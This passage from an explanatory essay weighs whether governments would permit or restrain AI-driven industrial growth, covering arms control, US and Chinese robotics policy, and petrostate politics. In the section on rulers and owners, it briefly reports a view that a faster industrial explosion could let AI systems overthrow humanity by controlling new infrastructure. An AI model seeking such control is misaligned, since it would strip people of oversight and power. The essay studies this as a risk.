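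Labour rules could also cap growth. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. If a similar law required one supervisor for every 30 industrial robots, and 10 million people took such jobs, the country could run 300 million robots. In Binder's model, the United States has hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year, so the law would allow several doublings, after which the number of robots could grow only as fast as the number of supervisors.

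### Could a country afford to hold back?

A government that kept such a cap for decades would be choosing to limit growth. Binder doubts this could last. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman similarly argues that countries that delay would face rivals whose economies become 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large.

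In the earlier example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year. After t years, the one that reinvests everything produces e^(0.4t) times as much as the one that reinvests half. The table extends the example to later years and slower growth.

| Maximum growth rate per year | Lead after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | 7.4 times | 55 times |
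| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The pressure to compete is therefore strong only if growth is fast. At a maximum growth rate of 0.1, a country that reinvested half would have years to watch its rival and change course. If shortages or clumsy robots slowed growth, governments would find restraint easier.

A larger economy doesn't guarantee that a country can conquer a poorer one. A country with nuclear weapons could deter a rival whose economy was many times larger, unless the rival used its industry to build effective defences. Some governments might accept being poorer if they felt safe.

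### Technologies that states have turned down

Governments have often given up profitable technologies. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for half a century. These choices cost some income, but no rival country grew several times larger as a result, so they show only that countries can give up modest gains.

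Japan is harder for Binder's argument to explain. Its rulers cut off most foreign trade and travel in the 1630s and kept the country largely closed until American warships arrived in 1853. A state can evidently forgo a lot of growth for two centuries if its rivals are distant and grow slowly. A rival whose industry doubled every year or two would become a military threat much sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because AI promises military power as well as income. Arms control has worked imperfectly. Nuclear weapons have spread, but only nine states have them, far fewer than could build them. The strongest states kept theirs, however, and preventing an industrial explosion would require those same states to hold back.

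Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how, from the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its new machines to itself by restricting machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from others, but it is weak evidence about whether a country can restrain itself, because England was industrialising as fast as it could.

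One argument is that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Governments could at first restrict the largest AI training runs, which need so much computing power that they are hard to hide. But as algorithms and chips improved, smaller systems would become just as capable, and enforcement would require more and more surveillance. This argument is weaker for factories. Satellites could still spot a steelworks even as software improved, and a government that couldn't stop people running AI could still refuse to connect factories to the grid.

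Countries could therefore verify a treaty on industrial growth more easily than one on software, and AI might help. In an April 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss automated arms inspection, which would check compliance without revealing confidential information. Agreeing on limits would be harder, since a factory that makes lorries can also make military vehicles.

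*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when countries drop AI rules to win a race, they leave every country vulnerable, including themselves. It also disputes that the winner would keep a lasting lead. That second argument applies less to industry, because a rival can run a copied AI system almost immediately but still has to build a factory after copying its blueprints. The argument about shared vulnerability applies to both AI and industry, and it gives competing states a reason to negotiate.

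### What the United States and China were doing in 2025

Official policy in both countries favoured more robots. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House described a race for global dominance in AI. It recommended speeding up permits for data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure, and meeting with industry to discuss weaknesses in the supply chains for robots and drones. In September, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. Tariffs could encourage American production in the long run, but would make a build-out more expensive at first, because American factories buy many of their machines abroad.

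China's government named embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, as an industry of the future in its March 2025 work report. In August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets of more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan, published in October, also listed embodied AI as a source of growth. But in November, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, warned of a possible investment bubble among the country's more than 150 makers of humanoid robots.

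These policies suggest that neither government wanted to hold back robotics when robots were few. They are meant to make industries more competitive and supply chains safer, not to create factories that multiply without workers. Either government might change its mind if millions of voters or party members were losing their jobs.

### Could authoritarian states build faster?

Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed this question in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation Forethought published in January 2026. They considered why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and whether such a state could become the dominant industrial power even if a rival reached human-level AI first.

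An authoritarian government could build faster by clearing land and overriding objections, and raise saving by holding down consumption. Building faster would help more at first. In Binder's transition model, cutting the average construction lag from a year to six months brings the first doubling forward by a year and a half, whereas very high saving adds little speed early on.

China builds factories much faster than most Western countries, but politics explains only part of the difference, because China also has more suppliers and more recent practice. Democracies can suspend their usual rules too. In the Second World War, American tank production expanded faster than Soviet tank production, though the Soviet Union was fighting off an invasion.

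Authoritarian states may also be worse at deciding what to build. One listener to the Forethought conversation argued that advanced AI could do the calculations that markets do, but would struggle to learn what people want without prices. This would be a serious problem in planning consumer goods, but less so in the early build-out, when the main products are steel, machine tools and power stations.

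### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone. He calls the post speculative and says its conclusions are tentative.

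Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, and grows at 0.59 a year while the rest of the world grows at 0.03. To match the rest of the world's combined output, it would have to triple its output relative to theirs, which takes ln(3)/0.56, or about two years. A country with 1% of world output would need about eight years. If people consumed enough to reduce the country's growth to 0.32, these times would be about four and 16 years.

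If other countries start two years later and then grow just as fast, the first country instead reaches about half of world output and stays there, because steady growth at the same rate doesn't widen its lead. To pull further ahead, it would need its growth to keep accelerating, for example through better technology that others couldn't copy.

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is right once the economy is doubling every year, but growth is slower at the start of a build-out. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, the leader has four times its original electricity output after 6.6 years, while a rival two years behind has about 2.2 times its original output. If they started with equal output, the leader now produces about 1.8 times as much electricity as the rival. Its lead in weapons could be larger,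 because machinery production grows much faster than electricity at first.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, and its technology improves during that time. A country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many tanks, but no better ones. It would gain a technological lead only if it used the extra output for research and the research succeeded.

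A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a long enough head start in AI, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Secrets would also be safer once AI systems had replaced the people who might leak them. But avoiding attack and embargo would be most of the difficulty. A small nation would need imported ore, machines and chips for years, and its neighbours would have strong reason to stop selling once they saw it pulling ahead.

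### States that need neither workers nor soldiers

Binder's more troubling claim is that automation could weaken citizens' power over their own governments. Governments need people to pay taxes and fight wars, so citizens can put pressure on them by striking, evading taxes or refusing to fire on a crowd. A government that took its revenue from automated factories and relied on robots for its defence could ignore these threats. Binder compares workers to the horses that engines made surplus, and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Rulers of petrostates can neglect their people because they live on oil revenue.

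He cites no research for the comparison, and political scientists disagree about it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. But countries with oil may also differ in other ways, such as how they were governed before they found it.

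Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries more authoritarian in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began keeping far more of the revenue.

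If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effects depend on who receives the money. A state that owned the automated factories would resemble a modern petrostate. If the factories were privately owned, the government would still depend on their owners for taxes, whether those were millions of citizens with shares or a few families or firms.

Some oil states do provide for their people. In an opinion article, Mahroum (2019) notes that Arab states have distributed surplus resources to society, and suggests that automation could strengthen this arrangement. But citizens who depend on state payments have little bargaining power if the payments stop. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. It still needed taxpayers and soldiers, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

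Today's rulers and owners wouldn't necessarily gain from an industrial explosion. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He uses these examples to argue that AI able to do all human work would gradually disempower people in general. Davidson and Hadshar write in a note for Forethought that a faster industrial explosion could let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of taking over depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

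### From possible to likely

Vasco Grilo objects that Binder's analyses show what is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This objection is especially relevant to politics, because input-output tables can be used to estimate how fast industry would grow if governments allowed it, but not whether they would. Binder's prediction that "someone would say yes" comes closest to an argument about likelihood, and its strength depends on how many countries could go ahead and how independently they would decide.

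Suppose ten countries could build a self-growing industrial base, and each has a 20% chance of allowing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If only two countries could build it, the chance is 36%. If all the countries follow the same treaty or react to the same disaster, the chance could be as low as 20%, however many there are.

Probably only a few countries could build a self-growing industrial base at first. The United States and China already have nearly all the industries they would need, but most other countries would have to import machinery and chips. Because only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, a few governments acting together could hold others back for years. This would become harder as more countries learned to make the missing parts.

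These probabilities are invented, and they assume that the technology works. If the chance of that were 50%, the 89% would fall to about 45%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate roughly even odds of explosive growth this century, taking both technology and politics into account. Their estimate is also a judgement, and they caution against high confidence in it.
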